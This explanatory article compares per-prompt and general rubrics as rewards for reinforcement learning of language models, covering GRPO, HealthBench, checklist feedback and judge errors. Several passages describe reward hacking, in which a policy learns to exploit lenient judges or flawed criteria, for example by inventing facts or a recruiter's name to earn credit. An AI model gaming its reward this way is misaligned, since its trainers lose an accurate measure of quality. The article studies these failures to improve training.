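# Per-prompt rubrics and general rubrics as rewards for training language models

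## How a rubric becomes a reward

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks that have no single right answer, such as medical advice, scientific explanation or everyday writing. A second language model checks each response against a written list of criteria, and the share of criteria the response meets is the reward that training tries to increase. A per-prompt rubric is a list that an expert or a language model writes specifically for one prompt. A general rubric is a fixed list used for every prompt, or for every prompt of one task. The two kinds of rubric can rank the same pair of responses in opposite orders, in which case each trains the model to favor a different response.

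### Tasks without an automatic check

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) writes responses, each response gets a score, called the reward, and an update to the model makes high-scoring responses more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer program can supply the reward. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this. The model had to put its final answer to a maths problem in a box so that a rule could compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code against test cases. Training with rules of this kind raised the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

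Writing an email that turns down a job has no single correct answer that a rule can check. Two good emails may have hardly a sentence in common, so counting the words an email shares with a reference answer reveals little about its quality. Guo and colleagues name writing as a task for which a dependable reward is hard to build. They also warn that the policy may find shortcuts to a high score when a model, rather than a fixed rule, assigns the reward. They still had to use such a model for general requests, but they limited it to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in their final round of training because they found that more steps could lead to these shortcuts.

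A reward model learns from many pairs of responses to predict which of the two a reader would prefer. Wolfe points out in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that a single preference label combines every aspect of quality, and the reward model can learn to reward something incidental, such as length or formatting. Another option is to skip the preference data and have a capable language model, called the judge, grade the response directly. A judge told only to rate an email from 1 to 10 has biases of its own. Wolfe lists a preference for longer answers, a preference for its own writing, and poor grading of problems it could not solve itself.

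A rubric lets the judge answer a narrow question, such as whether an email mentions the salary, instead of deciding how good the email is. The term comes from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), applies it to language models, defining a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria that a judge can check independently of one another. A criterion is a checkable statement, usually with a yes or no answer. A checklist is a rubric made up of yes/no questions.

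### The weighted sum

Most rubric training turns the judge's verdicts into a reward with one short formula. In the notation of Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the reward for a response $\hat{y}$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $k$ is the number of criteria, $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds criterion $j$ met and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is that criterion's weight. With positive weights the result lies between 0 and 1. If there is only one criterion, and a program checks it instead of a judge, the formula collapses into the verifiable reward of mathematics and coding. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes the weighted fraction of satisfied criteria as a common approach a year later, so the recipe has held up.

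The weights in the formula take only four values, which Gunjal and colleagues set by hand: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. A language model assigned each criterion to one of these categories. They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which lets the judge decide how much each criterion counts.

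Adding up separate verdicts in this way is called additive aggregation. It lets a response make up for failing one criterion by passing others, which a conjunctive rule (every criterion must pass) would not allow.

### From rewards to a push

A reward of 0.79 can be judged good or bad only by comparison. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares it with the rewards for the policy's other attempts at the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to replace an older algorithm that took more computing resources because it needed a second network, about the size of the policy, to estimate the expected reward.

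The policy first writes a group of $G$ responses to one prompt; Gunjal and colleagues used sixteen. The judge scores each of them, giving rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. GRPO then computes an advantage for each response:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

*COPO* (2025) describes the rule as making responses that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response gets the same advantage. To keep updates small, training caps how much credit one update can give for changing a token's probability and penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy.

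If all the responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) notes, the training signal fades. Likewise, a criterion contributes to training only if the policy's responses score differently on it. A criterion that all sixteen responses meet, or that all sixteen fail, adds the same amount to each reward, and the subtraction cancels it.

Weights also matter less often than one might expect. Suppose that fifteen responses meet the whole rubric and the sixteenth misses one criterion. The sixteenth gets an advantage of about −3.9 and the rest get about +0.26, whether the missed criterion had a weight of 1.0 or 0.3, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the gap in scores. Weights matter when different responses fail different criteria, since they then determine how one failure compares with another. So a single bad criterion, even a minor one, can steer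 an update at full strength if it is the only one that distinguishes the responses.

### One email, two rubrics

Suppose a user asks for an email of at most 100 words that declines a job offer, mentions the salary and leaves future opportunities open. The policy writes two emails. Email A meets all of these requirements but invents a rival offer. Email B omits the salary but is otherwise sound. The table shows an accurate judge's verdicts on both emails under a per-prompt rubric with four criteria and a general rubric with five equally weighted criteria.

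| Rubric | Criterion | Weight | Email A | Email B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-prompt | At most 100 words | 1.0 | met | met |
| Per-prompt | Declines the offer | 1.0 | met | met |
| Per-prompt | Mentions the salary | 0.7 | met | not met |
| Per-prompt | Keeps the door open | 0.7 | met | met |
| Per-prompt | Reward | | 3.4 / 3.4 = 1.00 | 2.7 / 3.4 = 0.79 |
| General | Accurate | 1.0 | not met | met |
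| General | Relevant | 1.0 | met | met |
| General | Concise | 1.0 | met | met |
| General | Clear | 1.0 | met | met |
| General | Polite | 1.0 | met | met |
| General | Reward | | 4 / 5 = 0.80 | 5 / 5 = 1.00 |

If the two emails form a GRPO group, the mean reward under the per-prompt rubric is about 0.90 and the standard deviation is about 0.10, so A has an advantage of +1 and B has −1. Under the general rubric the mean and standard deviation are almost the same, but the advantages are reversed, so the policy learns to write fewer emails like A instead of more. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so the per-prompt rubric reinforces A's sentence about the imaginary rival offer as strongly as the sentence that declines the job.

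The flip depends on what each list happens to contain, and adding one item to either list undoes it. Adding "does everything the prompt asks" to the general rubric gives both emails 5/6, and a tie provides no training signal for GRPO. If "invents no facts" is instead added to the per-prompt rubric with a weight of 1.0, B leads by 0.84 to 0.77. The general rubric that Gunjal and colleagues tested has only four items, but one of them requires a full answer to all essential parts of the question. The example therefore shows that one missing item can change the ranking, not that either kind of rubric is better.

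### Three ways the reward goes wrong

That missing line is a coverage gap, which is something that matters to quality but that no criterion checks. Both rubrics for the email have one. The per-prompt rubric doesn't check truthfulness, and the general rubric doesn't check whether the email does what the user wanted. Three of the four per-prompt criteria are presence-based, meaning they reward the email for containing something. "Accurate", in the general rubric, is absence-based because it requires the email not to have a fault. A rubric made up mostly of presence-based criteria can leave many faults unpenalized.

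A rubric error is a criterion that should be removed or rewritten. Suppose the rubric writer adds "thanks the recruiter by name" when the prompt gives no name. An honest email would fail, and one that makes up a name would pass. A criterion can also be too rigid (the salary must appear as an exact figure) or too vague for a grader to tell whether a response meets it.

The reward can be wrong even when the rubric is sound, because the judge can misapply it. If email B contains the words "your generous terms" and the judge counts them as a mention of the salary, B's score rises from 0.79 to 1.00 and the two emails score the same.

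Judge errors and rubric flaws need different remedies. A better judge removes judge errors, but it will apply a wrong criterion more faithfully than a poor judge would, and it cannot score what the rubric leaves out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measures the two kinds of problem separately. To isolate judge errors, it keeps prompts, responses and rubrics fixed and compares the training judge's verdicts with those of a held-out judge, a panel of three leading models from different companies used only for evaluation. Any disagreement then comes from the judging. To find rubric flaws, it compares strong judges that have the rubric with strong judges that do not, though this comparison does not separate missing criteria from wrong ones.

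Judge errors are common even before training can teach the policy to exploit them. On responses from an untrained policy to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and popular judge, disagreed with the panel's majority on 17% of medical verdicts and 24% of science verdicts. The larger GPT-OSS-120B disagreed on about 8% of each. The weakest candidate, Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrongly gave credit in 37% of its medical verdicts and wrongly refused it in only 1%. The panel is also imperfect, since its members agree with human graders only about as well as human graders agree with one another. But the tendency to give undeserved credit is worrying because a policy can learn to produce responses that earn it.

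Mahmoud and colleagues write that weaker, cheaper judges remain a common choice partly because stronger ones cost more. Grading with rubrics can take many verdicts. The medical rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues average 7.5 criteria, so if the judge takes each criterion separately, grading sixteen responses to a single prompt requires about 120 verdicts.

In a one-off evaluation, any of the three faults only makes the score less accurate. The faults do more harm in training, because each update moves the policy toward whatever raises the reward, including behavior that exploits them. The result is reward hacking, in which the reward rises while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls.

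### HealthBench

Much of the evidence on rubric training comes from medicine, and much of that from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. According to *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025), it consists of 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries. Most of the conversations are synthetic. Each conversation has its own rubric, and a judge model marks a response against it.

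HealthBench has criteria specific to one conversation and consensus criteria, which express what physicians agreed on for a type of situation and recur across many examples. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, count 3,671 conversations with at least one positive consensus criterion. One of their examples requires a referral to emergency care to appear early and clearly, which could apply to many emergencies, but a criterion that requires specific dosing for a clotting-factor infusion applies to one haemophilia patient. Even the specific criteria have more in common than their wording suggests. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, observe that reporting laboratory values correctly and describing a patient's symptoms without embellishment are both ways of staying faithful to the evidence.

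Each HealthBench criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for harmful behaviour. The haemophilia rubric, as Ravichandran and colleagues print it, gives 10 points for immediately telling the user to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for the dosing, and deducts 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. A response that mentions only the fluids totals −3. HealthBench divides this by the 25 positive points available to get −0.12, and Ravichandran and colleagues then raise any negative score to zero. In Mahmoud and colleagues' training reward, a response instead earns the 10 points by avoiding the fault, and the total is divided by all 35 points, so the same response scores 7/35, or 0.20. If negative scores were not raised to zero, the two rules would be equivalent for GRPO, because one is a shifted and rescaled version of the other and the advantage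 formula removes both changes. Raising them would give every response with a negative total the same reward, however bad it was.

HealthBench scores are largely per-prompt rubric scores, so a policy trained on per-prompt rubrics is evaluated in a format similar to its training. This affects any comparison between rubrics that uses HealthBench.

### From principles to checklists

General principles were used before per-prompt rubrics. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless using about ten principles in plain language. A model used a principle to pick the better of two responses, and its choices were used to train a reward model. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) tested a constitution that focused only on doing what is "best for humanity", and found it slightly weaker at discouraging particular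 bad traits than principles aimed at those traits. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) broke a safety policy into yes/no propositions, such as whether a refusal uses judgemental language, and fitted a reward to the answers. This was close to a modern rubric, though the rules still covered whole classes of request. In 2025 the criteria became specific to each prompt, first for testing in HealthBench and then for training in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), which extracts a checklist from each instruction, and in *Rubrics as Rewards*. By 2026, Chen and colleagues were describing systems that generate and revise their rubrics while the policy trains.

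## The case for writing a rubric for every prompt

Supporters of per-prompt rubrics point out that good answers to different prompts have little in common. A translation into Spanish has to be complete and in Spanish, while advice on a drug dose has to give a safe dose. A fixed list of criteria can require accuracy in both cases, but it cannot include the dose itself, so the judge has to work out what accuracy means each time. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues object to scoring with a few written principles because this assumes a fixed set of criteria can be comprehensive.

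In expert domains, much of a rubric consists of particular facts. When Mahmoud and colleagues sorted rubric items by what the judge must check, items requiring a specific assertion carried 49.4% of the weight. One such item requires a response to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which is too specific for a rubric meant to cover every medical question.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes general principles as a prior distribution over criteria, $P(\mathcal{R})$, fixed before anyone sees a prompt. A per-prompt rubric comes from the distribution conditioned on the prompt $x$, $P(\mathcal{R} \mid x)$. On this view, a general rubric ignores the most useful evidence about what to check, which is the prompt itself. However, most systems that use per-prompt rubrics keep only one for each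 prompt instead of averaging over several reasonable ones, and Shan and Shao interpret reward hacking as overfitting to that single estimate.

Another argument is that narrow questions leave the judge less to decide, so its verdicts can be very stable. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini, a cheap judge, was consistent on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, though, and *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) cautions that grading against criteria remains hard for language models, even if people assume it is easier than writing the response.

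General rubrics, like per-prompt ones, break quality into narrow questions, so evidence that a list works better than one overall score supports both. The case for writing a new rubric for each prompt needs a further argument, for example that such a rubric can include facts that a fixed one cannot.

### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues built two training sets of about 20,000 prompts each, one in medicine and one in science. For each prompt, a language model (GPT-4o for medicine, o3-mini for science) read the prompt and a reference answer, then wrote a rubric. They told the model to write between 7 and 20 criteria per rubric, and the average was close to 7.

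Every criterion had to be self-contained, so that someone without expertise could check it. One medical prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severely acidic blood should get over the first four hours. A standard formula gives a dose of 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends about 150 because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous. So the rubric requires the response to apply the formula, recommend about 150 mEq and explain why the first dose is only partial. A judge can check for that number without knowing how to treat the patient. But if the reference answer is wrong, the rubric will reward the same mistake.

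Two of the four importance labels are "essential", for facts and safety checks without which the response is invalid, and "pitfall", for common mistakes. In the medical set, 31% of criteria are essential and 13% are pitfalls. Explicit aggregation takes the weighted sum of separate verdicts, while in implicit aggregation the judge reads the whole labelled list and gives a single rating.

Gunjal and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, for 300 steps of GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In their main baseline, the same kind of judge rated responses from 1 to 10 (a Likert rating) without a rubric or reference answer. Implicit aggregation beat this baseline by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The GPQA gain is reassuring because the questions are multiple-choice and can be scored without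 a rubric.

Implicit aggregation also did better overall than explicit aggregation. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that fixed weights, though easier to interpret, can be brittle. This result fits poorly with the argument about narrow questions, since the judge gives a broad rating in the better method. The benefit may come mainly from telling the judge what to look for.

### What the reference answer adds

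Another experiment helps separate the effect of the rubric from the effect of the facts behind it. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts in six ways and tested each resulting model on 1,000 other prompts.

| Training method | Use of reference answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate expert answers | Policy copies it | 20.4% |
| Simple Likert rating | None | 23.9% |
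| Likert rating against a reference | Judge sees it | 31.7% |
| Generated rubric | None | 32.0% |
| Generated rubric | Rubric writer sees it | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | None needed | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer adds 7.8 points over the simple rating, and giving it a rubric written without a reference adds 8.1. The paper says that even the weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" the reference-based rating, but the difference is only 0.3 points. A rubric written from the reference answer adds about 4 points more than either. Its total gain is still less than the sum of the two, presumably because a rubric and a reference answer both show the judge what a good response contains.

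Small differences in the table may be noise. In a separate test of rubric design, Gunjal and colleagues report 37.2% for what appears to be the same recipe that scored 35.9% here. That 1.3-point gap is larger than the 1.1-point lead of generated rubrics over human-written ones. The importance labels may not help, since removing them in the same test raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%. The less important criteria do seem to help, since keeping only the essential ones lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%.

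The choice of rubric writer mattered somewhat when no reference was available. Rubrics from GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2%, and rubrics from the much smaller Qwen-7B led to 31.9%. Even the policy trained with the small model's rubrics scored 8 points higher than the one trained with the simple rating. But some of that gain may come from training in HealthBench's own format.

Rubrics also seem to help weak judges most. Gunjal and colleagues took about 3,000 health answers that clinicians had approved and used o3 to write a worse version of each. Judges of different sizes then scored both versions. Every judge scored the approved answer higher more often with a rubric than without one, and the smallest judges improved most. The test may overstate the benefit of rubrics, because the approved answer is also the natural reference for writing a rubric.

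The pattern is less regular when the judges supply rewards for training. With Qwen-7B as the judge, a rubric raised the policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7%. With Qwen-14B, the score rose only from 24.9% to 25.0%. The gains were 0.8 points with Qwen-32B and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini. In training, the claim about small judges therefore depends largely on the Qwen-7B result.

### Giving the judge the answer key

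The strongest argument for per-prompt rubrics is that they can give the judge privileged information, which is available during training but hidden from the policy, the model being trained. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) traces the idea to Vapnik and Vashist (2009). The rubric writer puts facts from a reference answer or document into the criteria. The judge reads the criteria, but the policy sees only the prompt. The judge can then grade work it could not have produced, as an examiner can with an answer key.

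A rubric written for the prompt helps a judge grade responses to problems it cannot solve itself, so the judge need not be more capable than the policy. Viswanathan and colleagues use the term "generator-verifier gap" for the difference in difficulty between writing a response and checking it. They argue that the gap narrows when the judge must also decide which aspects of the response to consider.

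Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, with a frozen copy of the original policy as the judge. A language model extracted research goals from published papers and wrote a rubric for each, using the full paper. A second model cut each rubric from 15 items to 10. The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, saw only the goal and had to propose a research plan, which the frozen copy graded with the rubric. The judge had the same abilities as the policy before training, so any advantage it had came from the material it could read.

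Machine learning experts compared the plans for 100 goals and preferred the trained model's in 70% of their assessments. They also rated 84% of the rubric items as necessary for a good plan. The trained model did worse on feasibility, where it won only 36.4% of comparisons, because its plans had become more complicated. The rubric accounts for only part of the improvement, since the judge also had a reference solution and checked each part of the plan against seven general guidelines.

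The same papers were much less useful as material to imitate. When Goel and colleagues trained a smaller model to copy reference solutions, the share of rubric items it satisfied fell from 12.0% to 3.4%, while reinforcement learning with rubrics raised it to 21.7%. The reference solutions were vague summaries, so the result probably understates how well imitation can work. But imitating expert answers also came last in the HealthBench experiment.

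*Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement formally. Each task has a prompt $x$, a hidden source $g$ and a rubric $\mathcal{R}$. The policy writes a response $y$ from $x$ alone, and the judge scores $y$ using $x$, $g$ and $\mathcal{R}$. In the experiment, $g$ was a passage from one of about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. Training Llama-3.1-8B with these rewards raised its score on unseen questions from 26.1% to 71.7%.

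That number is hard to interpret because the same judge supplied the training rewards and the final scores, so the policy could have improved just by learning what this judge scores highly. The GPQA-Diamond scores are better evidence because they don't depend on a judge. They rose from 24.2%, about what guessing among four options would achieve, to 32.3%. But this was a single training run, and Bhattarai and colleagues did not compare it with a general rubric.

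They also give two mathematical reasons for preferring a list of criteria to a single verdict. One is that a list allows partial credit, so responses within a GRPO group tie less often. The four weighted criteria for the job-offer email can produce nine different rewards, whereas a pass-or-fail verdict can produce only two.

The other reason is that a list averages out random errors by the judge. Suppose that the error in each verdict is independent and has variance $\tau^2$. The error in the normalized weighted sum then has variance

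$$\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

For the email's per-prompt rubric, $M_{\text{eff}}$ is about 3.9, so the variance is roughly a quarter of that of a single verdict. The general rubric has five equally weighted criteria, so its $M_{\text{eff}}$ is 5. The general rubric does slightly better by this measure, and the argument gives no reason to prefer criteria written for one prompt. Averaging also does not remove errors that criteria share, so adding criteria will not correct for a judge that is lenient on all of them.

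A judge can also get privileged information from the reference answer alone, without per-prompt criteria. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested this on twelve questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Six inexpensive judges graded the same answers with the full marking scheme, with only the official answer, and with neither. Lin measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between answers, where 1 means the judges are interchangeable. Reliability was 0.880 with the full scheme and 0.888 with only the official answer. With neither, it fell to 0.628 and the scores became more generous.

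In Lin's experiment, then, the facts accounted for almost all of the effect. The HealthBench results point the other way, since a rubric written from the reference answer scored 35.9% and a rating against the reference itself scored 31.7%. The difference may come from the kind of question. An official exam answer often settles what deserves credit, but a good reply to a health question does not show which of its parts were essential. Lin also measured the consistency of grading, which does not establish how well a policy would learn from the grades. A more direct test would give the judge a general rubric and the reference answer, but none of Gunjal and colleagues' training methods does this.

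### Checklists from instructions

Many prompts have no reference answer, and the instruction contains most of the requirements for a response. Viswanathan and colleagues developed Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback for such prompts. They began with 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and considered two ways to turn an instruction into a checklist.

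In direct generation, a language model lists the requirements in the instruction. Candidate-based generation first collects responses of varying quality from four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then lists the ways a response could fail and gives each item a weight from 0 to 100. The collected responses can reveal problems that would not be obvious from the instruction alone.

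Viswanathan and colleagues compared candidate-based and direct checklists by hand on 50 instructions, and preferred the candidate-based checklist for 56% of them and the direct one for 38%. The clearest difference was that 90% of candidate-based items checked only one thing, compared with 68% of direct items. GPT-4o also rated the candidate-based checklists better overall on 500 instructions, but it rated them less comprehensive (64.8% against 69.2%), whereas the human comparison found them more comprehensive.

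The type of checklist affected the training results. On IFEval, a benchmark of mostly mechanical constraints such as word limits, the starting model followed 75.0% of prompts under the looser scoring rule. Training with candidate-based checklists raised this to 77.3%, but training with direct checklists lowered it to 74.3%. Having a separate checklist for every prompt was evidently not enough to improve the score. The final method used candidate-based checklists and added one universal requirement to each.

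The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes two responses to each instruction. The 72B model then scores each response on each item from 0 to 100, 25 times, and the method averages these scores to reduce noise. If a short program can check an item exactly, such as whether the text contains a required word, the method averages the program's result (0 or 100) with the 72B model's score. The response's total is a weighted average of its item scores.

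Viswanathan and colleagues use these totals to label preference pairs rather than as rewards in GRPO. They keep the 40% of response pairs that differ most on at least one item and mark the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the policy to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Because DPO works from a fixed set of pairs, the judge does not have to grade new responses during training.

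In one example, the task is to translate a greeting into Spanish. A judge without a checklist gave 100 points to both a correct translation and a jumble of text in several languages, and a program check also passed both. With the checklist, the judge gave 95.2 to the correct translation and 0 to the jumble.

The grading took a lot of compute, about four days on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors. Taking five scores instead of 25 cut the time by more than half and kept the gains on two instruction-following benchmarks, but results became less consistent on FollowBench, which tests harder combinations of constraints.

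### Results against other rewards

Viswanathan and colleagues compared checklists with four other ways to choose the preferred response, using the same instructions and DPO for each. The first two use Skywork and ArmoRM, which are reward models trained on preference data. In the third, called the "AI judge", the 72B model gives an overall score, again averaged over 25 samples, using one fixed prompt and no checklist. In the fourth, the UltraFeedback method, the 72B model rates every response on instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty.

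The table gives prompt-level scores for IFEval and the average share of constraints satisfied for FollowBench. InFoBench measures the share of an instruction's requirements that a response meets. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use more ordinary requests and report how often a model's response beats a fixed opponent's. The second number for each adjusts for style or length.

| Source of preferences | IFEval (loose / strict) | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard (raw / adjusted) | AlpacaEval (raw / adjusted) |
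|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 75.0 / 72.5 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 51.3 / 42.8 | 33.5 / 36.2 |
| Skywork | 75.8 / 68.0 | 82.0 | 79.4 | 55.1 / 50.3 | 44.8 / 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 73.8 / 70.2 | 83.5 | 81.2 | 50.8 / 46.4 | 37.6 / 38.1 |
| AI judge | 73.0 / 68.9 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 51.0 / 44.4 | 28.8 / 33.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.5 / 69.1 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 52.8 / 47.9 | 33.7 / 38.7 |
| Checklists | 77.3 / 72.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 54.6 / 48.4 | 36.2 / 37.1 |

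Checklists are the only method that beats the starting model on every reported measure, though the gain on strict IFEval is 0.1 points. They work best when an instruction contains many constraints. On FollowBench, the share of responses that satisfied every constraint rose from 71.4% to 75.3%. The largest improvement, from 60.0% to 66.4%, was for constraints on content, such as a request to consider inflation when discussing interest rates. Training with Skywork lowered the share for content constraints to 52.8%.

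Skywork outscores checklists on AlpacaEval by 8.6 points before the adjustment for length and by 4.4 points after it. It also leads slightly on Arena-Hard. A reward model trained on human choices may capture qualities of ordinary conversation that a list of requirements misses.

These comparisons mostly test a per-prompt rubric against no rubric. Skywork, ArmoRM and the two Likert methods in the HealthBench experiment don't use one. The AI judge is a useful control because it shows how the same model performs without a checklist, but it gives one overall score under a fixed prompt. Only UltraFeedback resembles a general rubric, because it scores the same four aspects for every prompt.

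Checklists clearly beat UltraFeedback on the three benchmarks with explicit constraints. The results are closer for ordinary requests, where checklists lead by half a point on adjusted Arena-Hard and trail by 1.6 points on adjusted AlpacaEval. The methods differ in more than their criteria, since UltraFeedback uses a 1-to-5 scale and has no program checks. Gunjal and colleagues trained a policy with their four-item general rubric, and it did worse than those trained with their per-prompt rubrics.

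The starting model matters too. When Viswanathan and colleagues started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, fine-tuning on WildChat responses produced better results on FollowBench than checklists did, with 55.8% of responses meeting every constraint compared with 51.7%.

Checklist scores are also worse than specialized reward models at predicting which response people prefer. On the safety part of RewardBench, which tests such predictions, checklist scores are right 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Skywork. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore say their method is no substitute for safety training. Yet checklists improved policies more consistently. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automated rewards, treats this as evidence that breaking a reward into parts can help even when the resulting grader is less accurate.

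### Other ways to write the criteria

Later methods differ mainly in what the rubric writer is given. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) gives it only the instruction. The writer first reasons about what the user wants and how a response might fail while seeming relevant. It then labels each criterion as a hard rule, which an acceptable response must obey, or a principle, which a response can satisfy to some degree. It should keep only criteria that follow from the task and that substantively different good responses could meet.

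Other methods show the rubric writer responses to compare. *MatrixReward* (2026) provides four ranked answers and asks for three to five criteria that explain important differences between them. It tells the writer not to treat the ranking as certain, mention the answers in the criteria or reward length for its own sake. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares the policy's current responses with those of a stronger teacher model, so the criteria can change as the policy improves. The judge sees the resulting criteria but never the teacher's responses.

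Comparing example responses suits GRPO because it directs the rubric writer toward qualities on which responses differ. But the writer may overlook a fault that all the examples share. Writing from the instruction alone avoids that dependence on examples, though Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *RubricHub* that it often produces generic or invented criteria, a problem they call rubric drift.

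Their own method has three stages. First, a language model writes criteria using a sample response and a set of principles for good rubrics. Next, the method repeats this with several models and merges the results to reduce the effect of any one model's blind spots. Finally, a model compares two strong responses and adds harder criteria. For a programming task, a harder criterion could be whether correct code also handles an unusual case efficiently.

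Li and colleagues tested the stages by training Qwen3-14B-Base. With rubrics written directly by GPT-5.1, the model scored 60.9% on HealthBench. Adding the sample response and principles raised the score to 63.8%, merging raised it to 65.0%, and adding the harder criteria raised it to 66.2%. The harder criteria made a larger difference on LLMEval-Med, another medical benchmark, where they raised the score from 75.6% to 79.5%.

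RubricHub also rewrote the rubrics for the medical questions from Rubrics as Rewards. A policy trained with the original rubrics scored 47.7% on HealthBench, and one trained with the new rubrics scored 62.1%. The comparison shows how much the content of a per-prompt rubric can matter, but it does not isolate the effect of the three-stage method. The new rubrics came from more recent models and were probably much longer, since medical prompts in RubricHub average more than 30 criteria. Rubrics generated directly by GPT-5.1 had already led to a score of 60.9% on RubricHub's own questions, so newer models and longer rubrics may account for most of the gain.

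A rubric writer can also learn from human preferences. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses GRPO to train the writer. For each research question, the writer proposes several rubrics, and a rubric earns a higher reward if it ranks the report that people preferred above the one they rejected. A judge model also rates the rubric's quality, and rubrics in the wrong format receive a penalty. The writer can therefore learn what readers value even when the instruction doesn't mention it. But it can also learn to reward polished but inaccurate reports if the people who compared them missed the errors.

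## The case for one general rubric

Bad answers to different prompts often share the same faults, even though good answers to those prompts contain different things. Invented citations and padding, for example, are faults in both a legal memo and a travel plan. The case for a general rubric starts from the idea that one list can forbid such faults for every prompt. People can also read a short list, debate it and correct it. Applying the list to another prompt requires no new criteria, so it adds no new mistakes to the rubric.

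### Faults that recur

The argument is strongest when the fault is a falsehood. In the job-offer example, one email invents a rival offer. A rubric writer who sees only the prompt has no reason to expect that invention, and the policy could make up many other facts. The criterion "Invents no facts" covers all of them, on any prompt. A per-prompt rubric can include the same line, but the writer then has to remember to add a general criterion to every rubric.

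Per-prompt rubrics do seem to rely on general criteria. *ARES* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that writes a separate rubric for each prompt and uses negative weights to penalize common failures, such as hallucination, irrelevant information and unsafe recommendations. None of these is specific to one prompt. However, a sample rubric in the paper also deducts points for omitting the distinction between two amino acids, which no general rubric would mention.

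Preference data also suggests that people's standards overlap. In *AutoRule*, Wang and Xiong (2025) had a language model extract rules separately from two collections of ranked responses. One collection's rule about checking answers against the given context agreed with a rule from the other 95.4% of the time. Such figures can overstate the overlap, since two rules that nearly every response satisfies will usually agree even if they are unrelated. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) applies the idea to reasoning by building a list of recurring faults from examples.

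A general rule against false statements does not help a judge recognize one, such as an unsafe dose of sodium bicarbonate. A trainer can partly solve this problem by showing the judge a reference answer along with the general rubric. In *PaperGym* (2026), the judge sees a reference answer while grading research plans on seven general criteria, such as whether the plan has overlooked flaws, although it also applies a per-prompt rubric. Reference answers can be wrong, and each prompt needs its own, so this method is less simple than using a general rubric alone.

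### A million criteria to read

The ARES dataset has 101,847 prompts and 1,108,163 criteria. One person reading each criterion for one minute would need about 18,500 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work, and a minute is short for checking a medical claim. At the same pace, a general rubric with 60 criteria takes an hour, so several people could read all of it and discuss the criteria they disagree on.

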